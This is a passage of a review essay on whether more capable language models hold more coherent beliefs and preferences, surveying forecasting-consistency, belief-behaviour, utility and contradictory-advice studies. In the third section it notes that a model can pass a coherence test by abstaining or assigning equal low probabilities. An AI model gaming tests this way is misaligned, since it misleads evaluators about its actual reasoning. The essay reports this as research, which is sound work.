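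But the conflicts almost disappeared when the researchers asked all 14 questions about a single day in one session. This pattern resembles Cherniak's explanation of human inconsistency, in which people miss conflicts because they don't bring the relevant beliefs to mind at the same time. Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, also made the model less coherent.

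In an earlier study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested whether forecasts followed particular rules, such as that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 percent. According to Andrews and Sarkar, they also found that more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Their checks covered only selected rules, so a set of forecasts could pass them all and still be incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar's method, by contrast, finds any conflict within the set of questions it examines.

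A model can also score well on such tests by avoiding commitment. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) compared versions of Llama 3 with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on statements and their denials. The larger model had fewer violations, mainly because it abstained more often. A model can get a perfect score on that test without any reasoning if it always gives a statement and its denial the same probability, as long as that probability is 50 percent or less. Giving both 10 percent would pass, even though the two probabilities are incoherent because they don't add up to 100 percent.

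Even strong models fall short of exact coherence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little coherence by a strict formal standard, and recommends treating coherence as a matter of degree. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. The models' probabilities drifted at first, even though a model's own guesses are no evidence about the right answer. They settled only after many repetitions.

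### Whether one belief explains many decisions

An agent can state coherent probabilities and then ignore them when it acts. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions about the same unknown fact, some to be answered with a probability and others with a decision.

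They then estimated a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions ordered 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

The decisions came in three equivalent forms. A model might be told to act if the probability of an event was above a third, told that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. An agent that maximised its average score would use the same probability threshold in all three. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was a bet, while the strongest models showed almost no such difference.

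This is good evidence that stronger models apply a belief more consistently. But it concerns one unknown fact at a time, so it doesn't test whether a model's beliefs about different facts can all be true together.

### Preferences and contradictory advice

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made the best-known case that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. They gave models thousands of choices between two outcomes, such as saving people in one country or another, and looked for a utility for each outcome that would explain the choices. Their statistical model allows for some randomness, so a small difference in utility makes one choice only slightly more likely than the other.

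Graham and colleagues report that the fit improved steadily as models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues also found that cycles among three options became rarer, falling below 1 percent in the largest models. An agent choosing at random would have a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three.

Critics question whether these choices reflect real preferences. A model with no preference between two countries must still name one, and may choose by some trivial association with their names. When Khan and colleagues (2025) added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B, but Ajayi and colleagues (2026) found that models at every level of capability often didn't. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that models' stated preferences don't predict their behaviour on real tasks.

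The result suggests that larger models are better at avoiding preference cycles within one list of choices. It doesn't show that a single set of preferences guides everything they do, since a good fit to one list is compatible with incoherence elsewhere.

Indifference and ambiguous questions can also make a coherent model give different answers to the same question. To reduce both problems, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 clear questions, such as whether it's fine to drive home after four beers. Most had an obviously better answer or serious consequences. They collected 20 answers to each question from each model, and a separate model grouped the answers so that one agent could not sincerely hold answers from two different groups.

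The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic took an average of about 1.06 positions per question. The researchers designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, so they don't conclude that these models are coherent. Several models they had retrained on narrow material did much worse. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure computer code took the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question. When they asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities.

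That version was also worse at mathematics, so a general loss of ability could explain some of its contradictions. But another retrained version was also less coherent than the original GPT-4.1, even though it scored 95 percent on the same mathematics test and the original scored 94 percent. The researchers had trained it on facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and it was as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked "Who are you?" Training can make a model much less coherent without making it less capable in other respects.

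### Bringing more together and fitting it together well

In the February LessWrong discussion, one commenter suggested that people who disagree about capability and coherence may be thinking of different properties. "Absolute coherence" is the ability to bring many things together, as in a long project. "Relative coherence" is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. Neither is a count of conflicts, so these terms don't correspond to absolute and relative incoherence as defined earlier.

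The commenter gave the example of someone who learns a mathematics textbook superficially and can solve its problems, but can't prove the theorems, doesn't see how they relate to other mathematics, and wouldn't recognise when they might be useful elsewhere. This person has become better at mathematics while their knowledge has become less integrated. Similarly, an infant can do only a few things and does most of them to get food or sleep, whereas an adult has many projects that could support one another better than they do.

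Another commenter pointed out that the new theorems don't undermine anything the student already knew, so they are more a missed opportunity than a conflict. Measures of inconsistency wouldn't detect the problem, and conflicts per belief would fall, as they would if the student memorised a telephone directory. An agent can therefore become less coherent in the commenter's relative sense while having fewer conflicts per belief.

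Others thought the distinction mattered little in practice. An AI that solves new problems through long chains of reasoning has to keep many steps consistent, and AI companies are trying hard to build such systems. This is a reason to expect capable systems to be coherent within a task, but less reason to expect coherence across their separate projects.

Under Cherniak's practical standard, a capable agent may reasonably leave some conflicts unrepaired. One commenter made the same point and added that the agent's other abilities may limit the damage. The commenter imagined an agent that could make itself more coherent but doesn't need to, because it is so much more intelligent than a more coherent rival that it can defeat it anyway. This was a hypothesis, and the commenter gave no evidence about how often extra intelligence outweighs incoherence. Repair is more worthwhile for an agent with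 very ambitious long-term goals, since it would benefit for longer.

### Which comparisons are fair

The studies compare very different numbers and kinds of answers:

| Study | What has to agree | Answers compared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hägele and colleagues | Repeated answers to one question | 30 or more |
| Graham and colleagues | Repeated answers to one question | 20 |
| Smolin and Wilder | Probabilities and decisions about one unknown fact | 16 |
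| Potash | Linked probabilities | 5 or 7 |
| Andrews and Sarkar | Linked probabilities | 14 in the main test |

Comparing two models on the same test is fair because both face the same constraints. The comparison is most informative within a model family, since models from different developers differ in much more than capability. On this evidence, stronger models usually satisfy a given set of constraints better, though GPT-OSS-120B's result is an exception.

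Comparing results across studies is much less reliable, because the studies measure different things. Error incoherence is a share of a model's mistakes, while guaranteed betting losses measure the size of a conflict among its probabilities, so a rise in the first can't offset a fall in the second. The expert survey doesn't measure conflicts.

None of these tests accounts for the extra constraints that a stronger model's extra knowledge could create. Suppose the stronger model's gaps are a third as large as the weaker model's, as Opus's were compared with Haiku's, but it has ten times as many groups of linked judgements. Its gaps would then total more than three times as much. Nobody has measured how many such groups either model has.

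It is also unclear whether separate sessions with a model should count as one agent. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just produced. A disagreement between two sessions may therefore be more like one between two people with the same education than a contradiction in one person's mind. Conflicts within a single session are a better guide to the coherence of an agent that carries out one long task.

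Testing all of a model's beliefs for coherence would be hard for the same reason that keeping them coherent is hard for the model, because the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of variables. Andrews and Sarkar sorted each day's return into four ranges, so four days have 256 possible outcomes. Their method uses one constraint for each outcome, so twenty days would need about a trillion constraints.
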